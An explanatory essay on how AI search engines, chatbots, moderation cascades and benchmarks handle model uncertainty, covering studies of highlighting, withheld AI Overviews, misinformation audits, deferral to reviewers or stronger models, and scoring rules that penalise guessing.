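In the car experiment, the colours led people to search more, but Li and Aral (2025) found the opposite in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed 4,927 people, a sample representative of American adults, real answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, such as inflation and vaccine schedules. Some saw orange highlighting on text with low certainty, and some saw both orange and green. Highlighting reduced trust and willingness to share the answer. People also clicked on fewer results and spent less time on them than people who saw the same answers without highlighting.

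This may be because the car buyers had to find a right answer and could query the tool again, while Li and Aral asked people to rate text already in front of them. Those people could distrust the answer and move on. Li and Aral conclude that showing certainty lowers trust whether the certainty is high or low, but no group saw only high-certainty marks, so they did not test the claim about high certainty.

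Adding references, by contrast, raised trust, and invented or broken references raised it as much as valid ones. A search engine that adds links and leaves out warnings will therefore look more trustworthy even if its answers are no better.

A company could remove doubtful text instead of marking it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this on 148 IBM employees. Participants read short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the individual facts were wrong, then judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

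| Treatment of the wrong facts | Right judgements | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 78% | 3.2 |
| Highlighted in orange | 66% | 3.2 |
| Replaced with "[..]" | 86% | 3.9 |
| Made vague ("another country" for "Paris") | 90% | 3.9 |

Removing or blurring the wrong facts worked clearly better than highlighting them, but the advantage over leaving the text unchanged could be due to chance. Highlighting may have done badly because people in that group checked less often. They opened Wikipedia on 37% of tasks, compared with 56 to 60% in the other groups, although that difference was not clear-cut either.

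People had decided which facts were wrong, so the system never hid a true one. A system using real confidence scores would sometimes delete correct information and leave errors in place. Readers of a shortened answer would have no way to notice, whereas a highlighted error stays visible.

### When Google shows an AI answer

Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the links in search results, are summaries that a language model writes from web pages. More than 2 billion people see them. Google says it shows one when it would add something to the ordinary results and its systems have "high confidence" in the quality. It says it holds them back on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that Google publishes neither the criteria nor the thresholds. The public therefore can't tell whether "high confidence"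 refers to a score for each answer or to a judgement about whole topics.

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared on 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Overviews appeared much less often for politically sensitive topics.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports a much higher figure for the United States in 2025, 67%. The mix of searches probably accounts for much of the gap. Only about 8% of Xu and colleagues' trending searches were questions, judging by the percentages they report, while Aral and colleagues used collections that included many questions. A search engine's coverage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what people searched for.

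Xu and colleagues also split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. About 4% conflicted with the cited page, and another 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Some of those claims may still be true.

This estimate covers only the answers that Google chose to show. Outsiders can't calculate the same figure for the answers it withheld, so they can't tell whether those answers were worse. A party in a lawsuit has the same difficulty with documents that fall below its opponent's cut-off.

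Google also doesn't usually tell users when it withholds an Overview. They see an ordinary page of links. For seven searches, Xu and colleagues found the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search" in a hidden element of the page's code. Without a notice, users can't treat a missing Overview as a warning, because it might mean that the model was unsure, that the topic was sensitive or that a summary would have added nothing.

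Google now shows AI Overviews for considerably more searches than it did when the feature launched in 2024. Early errors, including advice to eat rocks and to glue cheese onto pizza, drew wide attention. Google also gave wrong health answers. In one, it claimed that studies had found more infections in women who had abortions, but the study it relied on had found more in women who had decided against one.

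Google answered more health searches with AI Overviews in 2025 than in 2024. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 searches in both years. In the seven countries that had Overviews from the start, the share of health searches with an AI answer rose from 51% to about 72%. For searches about Covid, the worldwide share rose from 1% to 66%. Because the searches were identical, the change must have come from Google.

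Aral and colleagues link the jump in AI answers about Covid to the change of US president in January 2025, when a new executive order ended government efforts to curb Covid misinformation online. That is plausible, but two snapshots a year apart can't show when the change happened. Google may also have come to trust a better model, or to regard Covid as an ordinary topic. The AI answers about Covid cited sources only 50% of the time, compared with 92% for other topics, so readers more often had no sources to check on a subject where Google had until recently held back AI answers.

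Showing crisis hotline information is a long-standing safeguard in search, but it can work unevenly across languages. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) cites a finding that Google showed this information on 53% of English-language searches about suicide but only 13% of Spanish ones.

### Fewer refusals, more false claims

Chatbots that search the web have also become more likely to answer. The best-known record comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. It regularly prompts leading chatbots with false claims circulating online and records whether each reply repeats the claim, challenges it or declines to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the totals for ten chatbots. The last two rows below are calculated from the first two.

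| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Challenged the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard's headline is about the second row, and NewsGuard describes the change as a trade-off in which chatbots gained live web search and stopped declining to answer. But the share of replies that corrected the falsehood also rose, by 14 percentage points. The two years are almost equal overall if repeating a falsehood does as much harm as a correction does good, but 2024 was clearly better if it does twice as much.

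The choice of measure can even reverse the trend. In its monthly reports, NewsGuard (2025) used a "fail rate" that counts both refusals and false claims as failures. By that measure, the chatbots improved from 49% to 35%. Like many benchmarks, the fail rate rewards guessing over declining.

The rates varied widely between products. According to The Decoder, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its replies in August 2025 and Gemini in 16.67%. Perplexity repeated nearly half of the false claims, after challenging all of them a year earlier. The figures for Claude and Gemini correspond to 3 and 5 replies out of 30, so the gap may be only two replies.

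NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a lower rate of false claims, just over 28%, for January 2026, across 11 chatbots and 10 claims. NewsGuard draws its claims from current news, so the fall could reflect better chatbots or easier claims. Using the same claims each time would make the rounds comparable, but articles debunking them would pile up online and developers could prepare for them.

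Every claim in NewsGuard's test is false, so a chatbot that called every claim false would get a perfect score, and the test could not show how often it also rejected true stories. The percentages also don't describe news answers in general. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that chatbots return false claims in response to "news prompts" 35% of the time, but omits that NewsGuard built the prompts around falsehoods.

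### Ordinary news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran an audit with more ordinary questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about news and current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Poor sourcing was the most common issue, affecting 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's.

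These questions are closer to what people ask, but the 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue, which can include an accurate statement credited to the wrong newspaper, so it can't be read as a rate of false answers. Journalists from the participating broadcasters graded the answers. They know the sources better than most graders would, but their professional stake in how assistants credit their work may have made them strict about sourcing.

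The assistants seem to have improved during 2025. In a study published in February, 51% of answers to the BBC's questions had significant issues, compared with 37% in the later study, according to the security association ASIS.

The BBC/EBU toolkit for developers counts both an over-confident tone and "refusal to answer legitimate news questions" as faults. That is fairer than penalizing only errors or only refusals. But if journalists choose questions they know have good answers, a refusal will nearly always look like a mistake. The audit then can't show whether an assistant declines when the facts are not yet known, which is when declining would be most useful.

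In an older test of 200 queries about news sources, ChatGPT Search was the only product that never declined to answer. The Next Web reports that it was completely right on 28% of the queries and completely wrong on 57%. Perplexity had the lowest rate of wrong answers, at 37%. The Next Web wrote in May 2026 that these numbers had not improved, but it relied on other studies that asked different questions, so the comparison is rough.

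### The pull towards answering

Companies have commercial reasons to answer and to leave out hedges. People who used model-based search for the car task liked it far better than ordinary search, even though it had misled more than half of them on the last choice. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were the most accurate. But they were also less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for the group without hedges, so a real search engine would have lost customers by using this wording.

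Google also gains if people stay on its page. Xu and colleagues found Google's advertisements beside AI Overviews and sometimes above them, while at least half of the pages the Overviews cited depended on display advertising, which earns money only when someone visits. This doesn't prove that any company lowered its threshold for answering to raise revenue. In the IBM experiment, people trusted the system more when it left out the facts it had got wrong, which suggests that the aims of accuracy and revenue can coincide.

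There is also a good argument for answering more often, because a person who gets no answer will probably turn to the links. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports a test done with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though the standard for search engines was lenient. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge a false story in any way, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page supported the story.

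Access to live sources can also help. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web search and fewer refusals made chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts, while the chatbots spread more falsehoods on others. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited by Google's Overviews were more credible than the other results on the page, whereas Aral and colleagues had found them less credible a year earlier. The two teams used different ratings and searches, so it is unclear whether Google's sources improved in between.

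Kim and colleagues' results suggest roughly how accurate an answer must be to justify showing it. Compared with having no AI answer, an unhedged answer raised people's accuracy from 78% to 89% when it was right and lowered it from 65% to 33% when it was wrong. The loss from a wrong answer was about three times the gain from a right one, so on these figures showing an answer helps on average only if it has at least about a 75% chance of being right.

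Current models with web access are probably right more than 75% of the time on most everyday questions, so a search engine that often declined to answer would do more harm than good. The chatbots in NewsGuard's August 2025 test were right only 65% of the time. But the 75% threshold comes from eight medical questions on which people could find good information themselves. Where the ordinary links are poor, as NPR found them to be on propaganda, a less reliable answer can still be better than the links.

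### What users do when there is no AI answer

Li and Aral observed in 2025 that only search companies can test such designs on their live users, and thought the companies were unlikely to publish the results. Microsoft has come closest, as its researchers ran both the colour and the hedge experiments, but with mock search tools and paid participants. The evidence from real searches comes from researchers outside the companies, who have studied whether an AI answer appears at all.

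People click on search results less often when the page includes an AI summary. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis from July 2025 in which users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people very rarely click on the sources inside the summary. Both studies are observational, and Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short text can answer, so some of those users may not have needed to click.

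A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen deals with that problem by assigning people at random. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes it as a two-week study of 1,000 users. According to Xu and colleagues, Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, increased searches without any click by 33%, and did not make users more satisfied. So people open more websites when an Overview is withheld.

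Agarwal and Sen did not measure whether people who opened more websites ended up better informed. Their result is also an average over many searches, most of which Google would presumably answer. The gate matters on searches where the model's confidence is low, and some of those will also return uninformative or misleading links, so a person sent back to them may read more and still reach the wrong answer.

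## Content moderation and model cascades

When a search engine withholds an AI answer, the user still has links to read. In many automated pipelines, people review only the items with low confidence scores, so a wrong verdict with a high score takes effect without anyone checking it. Content moderation increasingly works this way because platforms receive far more posts than people can review.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts when a language model's verdict on a post is wrong and sends only the doubtful cases to human reviewers. Most of the researchers work at the company Zefr.

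### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

The language model receives the item and a definition of the content to look for, such as violence. It answers with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the definition doesn't determine the answer. Each answer is a single token, so its probability isn't split between different wordings.

A second, much simpler model then estimates the chance that the verdict is right. It uses three kinds of signal:

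- token probabilities, including the probability of the chosen digit and its lead over the runner-up
- the confidence the model states, from 0 to 100
- whether the model answered 2 or 3

Bachar and colleagues also had the models reason step by step, but they left this out of their reported results because it made the models more confident and worse calibrated.

The error predictor is a ridge regression, which computes a weighted sum of the signals and keeps the weights small because the signals overlap. The researchers trained it on items with known answers, using a target of 1 when the language model was right and 0 when it was wrong. Correct verdicts were much more common, so they dropped many of them from the training data. A final step converts the weighted sum into a probability.

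Suppose the model must decide whether a video of old rifles in a museum shows military conflict. It answers 1, with a probability of 55% for that digit and 35% for 0, and states a confidence of 85%. The stated confidence is high, but the narrow lead over 0 suggests doubt. The predictor combines these signals and estimates a 45% chance that the verdict is right. Because this is below the 50% cut-off, the video goes to a human reviewer. If the estimate had been 60%, the verdict would have stood without human review.

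### What the reviews saved

Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a review on the reviewer's time, and the cost of an error on the business a company would lose when customers left. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. The published totals for text imply about 54 cents per review and 85 cents per error.

By the cost rule, a review at that price is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 64%. The museum video has a 55% chance of error, so trusting the verdict has an expected cost of 47 cents, less than the price of a review. The system reviews it anyway because its cut-off minimizes a different formula:

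cost = missed errors × 85¢ + reviews × 54¢ − caught errors × 85¢

This credits each caught error twice, because catching an error already removes it from the first term, and the last term subtracts its cost again.

The researchers tested the system on two stored, labelled datasets: 1,680 English texts from OpenAI and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. They compared the predictor with simpler rules that used a single token-probability signal. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, gave about 900 verdicts in the text test, 150 of them wrong. The number of errors caught and the corrected costs below are calculated from the published totals.

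| Policy | Reviews | Errors caught | Published cost | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | about 103 | $132 | about $219 |
| Error predictor | 148 | about 100 | $38 | about $123 |

The predictor caught about as many errors as the best single signal with fewer than half the reviews, and that result doesn't depend on the cost formula. But when the cost is corrected, the saving over the single signal falls from the published 71% to about 44%, and the saving over having no reviews is only about 3%. For the other six models tested on text, the corrected cost was between $128 and $164, so reviewing cost more than trusting every verdict, slightly for some models and considerably for others.

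A cut-off chosen with the right formula would send fewer items to review and might save more. Cheaper reviews would also help. If a review cost 40% as much as an error, the same 148 reviews would reduce the total cost by about 27%. The paper's test of other review costs is unreliable. With the reviewed items held fixed, the total cost can only rise as reviews get more expensive, but the reported totals for GPT-4o mini go from 78 to 38 and then to 178.

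The predictor was less successful on videos, where it beat the best single signal at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones for only three of nine models. Each test had only 45 errors, so small differences mean little.

None of these tests ran on live traffic, although Bachar and colleagues describe their workflow as real-world. No reviewer read the escalated items, and the cost formula assumes that reviewers catch every error they see. A different mix of posts could also change the error rates. Outsiders can try to influence the scores used for routing, and the tests did not examine this.

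### Contested posts and costly mistakes

The right label for a post can be uncertain because the model may have misread the post or because people disagree about it. Yadav (2026, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*) tested whether one confidence score can identify both kinds of post, using 142,658 stored comments. Each comment came with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. The main model was a commercial one that returns probabilities instead of text. It cost $0.000025 and took about a tenth of a second per comment.

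The model's confidence did not predict where raters disagreed (its AUROC was 46%, and chance is 50%). Yadav then measured the model's uncertainty on six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and this raised the AUROC to 75%. The method did little better than chance (52%) on comments from another platform, where the task was to identify hate speech.

Disagreement is also a poor guide to which reviews save money. In Yadav's main example, leaving a toxic comment up costs 5, wrongly removing a harmless one costs 1, and a review costs 0.5. If p is the probability that the comment is toxic, leaving it up has an expected cost of 5p and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system can take the cheaper action without a review, so a review saves money only if both expected costs are above 0.5, which happens when p is between 10% and 50%.

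Review is most valuable for comments with a p of about 17%, where removing the comment and leaving it up each have an expected cost of about 0.83. At 50%, removal has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so reviewing those comments saves nothing. A platform may still want people to judge satire or coded language, but then it needs a signal that tracks disagreement, and it should count the reviews as a cost of that policy.

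The cheap model's raw confidence identified high-loss mistakes only by luck. The model labeled far too many comments toxic, and a raw score of 50% corresponded to a real probability of toxicity of about 24%, close to the 17% at which review is most valuable. After Yadav recalibrated the scores, reviewing the comments nearest 50% did slightly worse than reviewing comments at random. Yadav therefore recommends calculating expected loss directly when calibrated probabilities are available.

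### A cheap model first

A cascade defers to a stronger model instead of a person. A cheap model answers first, and a more expensive one answers only if the first model's score is below a cut-off.

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five sets of questions, using nine kinds of score. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on average than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

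Escalating a question to a stronger model helps only when the first model is wrong and the stronger one is right. Suppose the first model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the stronger model can answer 12 of those 30. A score that identified exactly the 30 errors would still waste 18 calls to the stronger model. A better score would identify the 12 questions that the stronger model can correct.

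Bouchard used simulated scores to test how much this matters. When each score had an AUROC of 90% and depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five question sets. Those gains disappeared, at the same AUROC, when the scores also reflected how hard the question was for the other models. A score can therefore be very good for detecting a model's errors and still be poor for deciding which cases to escalate.

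The measured savings also depend on whether every call is counted. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) tested a cascade on stored queries from a photo management system, where the models had to extract details such as the camera and lens. The small model took 47 milliseconds per query and the large one 142. Kotte rescaled the small model's score into a probability of error and reported a 31% saving over using the large model alone. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 93% to 91%.

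That calculation counts only the time of the model that gives the final answer, but the small model has to run first on every query to produce the score. The reported time implies that the cascade escalated about 53% of queries. Adding the small model's time on those queries reduces the saving to about 13%. Each escalated query takes about 190 milliseconds, so more than half of the queries are slower than they would be with the large model alone.

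### Errors hidden by a calibrated average

Kotte's rescaling reduced the calibration error from 12 points to 3, but well-calibrated scores can still be wrong for some kinds of question. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) explains that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can give scores far from the true probabilities.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers a score of 80%, and gets 95 of 100 film questions and 65 of 100 tax questions right. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, because 160 of the 200 answers are right, but it is 15 points too low for films and 15 points too high for tax. A system with a cut-off of 75% would accept all the answers, including the tax answers it should defer.

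This hidden error is called grouping loss. It can be measured as the average squared gap between the calibrated score and the true probability, which is 0.15², or 0.0225, in this example. Rescaling can't remove it because a film answer and a tax answer with the same score still have the same score afterwards. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) notes that rescaling can add grouping loss if it merges scores that were different.

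*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) reports substantial grouping loss in language models, though less in larger ones. Its method finds groups of cases whose scores are too high or too low, then uses the results to decide which cases to defer. According to a Papernotes summary, the researchers first calibrate the scores, then train a decision tree on labelled cases to find groups where the remaining errors tend to be in the same direction. They use each group's average error to correct its scores.

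Suppose a model has to say whether a person has a high income, and a wrong "yes" is as bad as a wrong "no". It estimates a 45% chance and answers "no". But its estimates for this person's group are 20 percentage points too low, so the corrected probability is 65%. "No" would therefore be wrong 65% of the time and "yes" only 35%. This case should go to a stronger model because answering "no" makes an error 30 percentage points more likely than answering "yes".

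Scores for the second person's group are 10 points too high, so the corrected probability is 35%. "No" is already the better answer, and the system keeps it, although an ordinary cut-off might have deferred both cases. The answer still has a 35% chance of being wrong, but if the person's profile doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, a stronger model reading the same profile can't determine it either.

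Melo and colleagues report that their cascades were more accurate and cheaper than competing methods. On a set of income questions, according to Papernotes, accuracy was 4% higher than with the largest model, Llama 70B, at about 30% of the cost. However, the method needs labelled cases from every important group, and an organisation that has them could also use the corrected scores to change the cheap model's answers directly. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) suggest multicalibration, a related approach that calibrates scores within many groups, as a cheaper alternative to fine-tuning.

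### A stronger model or a person?

A stronger model is far cheaper than a reviewer. Yadav estimates that leading models cost roughly 20 to 300 times as much per comment as the cheap one, or 0.05 to 0.75 cents. A review in Bachar and colleagues' text test cost about 54 cents. If an error costs 85 cents, a call to the stronger model pays for itself, even at 0.75 cents, when it raises the chance of a correct verdict by about 1 percentage point, while a review has to raise it by 64 points. These prices come from different tasks, but they differ so much that a platform would usually try the stronger model first.

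The stronger model can also usually answer within seconds or minutes, whereas a post sent to a person waits until a reviewer is free. Meanwhile, the platform must either leave a possibly harmful post up or hold back a possibly harmless one.

The main argument for sending a case to a person instead of another model is that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so a stronger second model's errors may not be more independent of the first's.

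People's errors seem to be more varied than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. But neither number measures how often a person and a model make the same mistake, and in the earlier test with GPT-5-mini, people did worse than the model on the questions where its confidence was lowest.

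A system can combine model cascades with human review. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* (2025) proposes sending a case from a cheap model to a stronger one when the uncertainty is too high, and then to a human expert if it is still too high. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) describes a way to skip some of the expensive calls. Small and large models tend to fail on the same cases, so the small model can sometimes predict that the large one would abstain too. Neither design catches the cheap model's confident mistakes, so both still need random checks of the accepted cases.

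## Scoring rules and training that reward guessing

A cascade can defer a doubtful case only if the first model's output shows doubt. How much doubt it shows depends partly on how developers trained and tested the model. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a main reason models still present guesses as facts.

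"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, opens with an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

### Why models guess

Part of the problem arises in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model will usually make errors on facts like birthdays even if its training text has no errors.

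The proof compares writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. On a test with equal shares of true and false statements, and apart from some corrections that are usually small,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting.

For birthdays that never appeared in the text, the model can sort correct dates from incorrect ones no better than chance, so nearly all the dates it writes for those people will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues roughly estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many facts the text leaves out. A model could avoid every error by always writing "I don't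 know", but it would then imitate the text very poorly.

Developers try to correct such errors in later training, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this removes many common misconceptions. But a model that answers "I don't know" scores lower on most tests than one that guesses. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 4 right. The second model scores 64% and the first 60%, although the second gave 36 false answers and the first gave none.

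Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench for software and GPQA for science. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Adding a separate test for invented facts would therefore change little, because a model that did well on it would score worse on all the others. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead. Nature published a version of the argument in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

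### A penalty that sets the threshold

Their proposal is to keep one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know", but to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The test's instructions would state the threshold t and the penalty. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

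With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so answering is better than saying "I don't know", which scores 0. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so "I don't know" is better. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would put the break-even point at 67%.) In the example of 100 questions, the model that guessed would fall from 64 points to −44, and the model that said "I don't know" would still score 60.

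A penalty for wrong answers sets a confidence threshold in the same way as the cost rule. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, acting on a right answer without review saves $5, while acting on a wrong one loses an extra $95. That loss is 19 times the saving, and a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer, against 1 point for a right one, gives the same 95% threshold as before. Partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect as a penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, answering is also worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

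Some exams for people already deduct points for wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. A small penalty may only cancel the benefit of blind guessing. On a question with five options, losing a quarter of a point for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 20%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly at random.

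Kalai and colleagues consider it essential to state the confidence threshold in the instructions. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a model that answers less often will score better under some penalties and worse under others, for reasons unrelated to how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. If the threshold is stated, the same model can adjust how often it answers. For example, it might answer 85 questions at a threshold of 50% and only 55 at 90%. Testers can then check whether its errors fall as they should when the threshold rises, without asking for a confidence score.

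### Can a model do anything but guess?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that rewards can't explain why language models guess, because a model must always produce a next token and its design includes no mechanism for withholding an answer.

A language model always produces next tokens, but those tokens can spell out "I don't know", and training can make those words more likely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise argues that invented facts are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns models that have only learned to imitate text. Public chatbots can also produce refusals, and in 2024 they declined nearly a third of NewsGuard's prompts.

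A more serious problem is that a model's confidence may not help identify which answers are wrong, as when two open models estimated the risk of sepsis. A penalty can encourage a model to use an existing signal of doubt, but if there is no such signal, the penalty can only make the model answer every question or none.

It is also hard to tell how much of the problem comes from scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, without separating them in an experiment. A model that invents a court decision may have no record of a suitable one, and may also have learned that inventing one scores better than admitting it doesn't know of one. Better search would help with the missing knowledge, but guessing would still be rewarded whenever the search found nothing useful.

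The penalties are somewhat arbitrary. Ideally they would match the harm each error does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task. Their scheme deducts the same number of points for every error, whether it is a wrong drug dose or a wrong birthday.

### Radiology's Last Exam

By July 2026, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India was using penalties of this kind in a medical benchmark, RadLE 2.0 (short for "Radiology's Last Exam"). The lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and compared the models with a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. For each case, a model could give a diagnosis with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, or say "I don't know".

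The test has 200 cases and a maximum score of 2,000. A right diagnosis with high confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one with high confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right, it scores 400. If it instead declines 80 doubtful cases, of which it would have got 20 right, it scores 800.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score |
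|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every case | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 400 |
| Declines 80 doubtful cases | 100 | 20 | 80 | 50% | 800 |

Declining doubles the score while accuracy falls by 10 points, so a ranking by accuracy would put the two in the opposite order.

Claude Fable 5 had the best score among the models, at 758, but Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy. The radiologists scored 988.7. The best models were close to them in accuracy, so much of the gap in scores seems to come from the models' confident errors. The CRASH Lab team said that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Openly available models and those trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

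Accuracy had risen quickly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) gives the lab's results for the first version of the test, which had 50 cases and counted only correct diagnoses.

| | Accuracy on the first version |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, three runs through the developer interface | 57% |
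| Gemini 3.0 Pro, one run on the web | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |

The two versions use different cases, so their scores are not directly comparable. Both sets are deliberately difficult, and neither measures how often a model would be wrong on the ordinary scans that make up most of a radiologist's work.

A separate index measures a model's readiness to hand cases over to a specialist. It combines the reliability of the diagnoses the model gives without handing over, the share of cases it handles this way, and its success at passing on uncertain cases. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first. The index is closer to what a hospital needs than the main score, which gives no points for a handover. But radiologists may not do well on the cases a model passes on, since they earned only about half the available points on the full set.

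The main score also subtracts as many points for a confident error as it adds for a confident right answer, so a diagnosis gains points on average whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Few hospitals would let software report a scan on its own at those odds. Raising the threshold to 90% would require a penalty nine times the reward.

### Training that rewards honest confidence

Training rewards change a model directly, while benchmarks influence it only when developers choose between versions or tune them to score well. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software scores them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that almost all successful uses of this method for reasoning base the reward only on whether the answer is right.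 The paper reports that such rewards often worsen calibration and lead to more wrong answers in other subjects. This supports Kalai and colleagues' case, because it means that both training and tests reward guessing.

The paper's remedy, called RLCR, asks the model for a confidence score after it has reasoned about the question, and includes that score in the reward. In its simplest form, the rule is

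reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for the gap between a forecast and the outcome. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81, but at 10% it loses only 0.01.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.27. If it states 60%, the average is 0.36, the highest possible for that answer. In general, the highest average reward is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right, so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR improved both accuracy and calibration. The model still answers every question, so coverage stays at 100% until someone applies a cut-off to the confidence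 scores.

Developers can also reward a model for saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the reward for "I don't know". The table shows how this should work for a model that has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, a 50% chance on each of 30 and a 10% chance on each of 20.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
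|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 62 | 38 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

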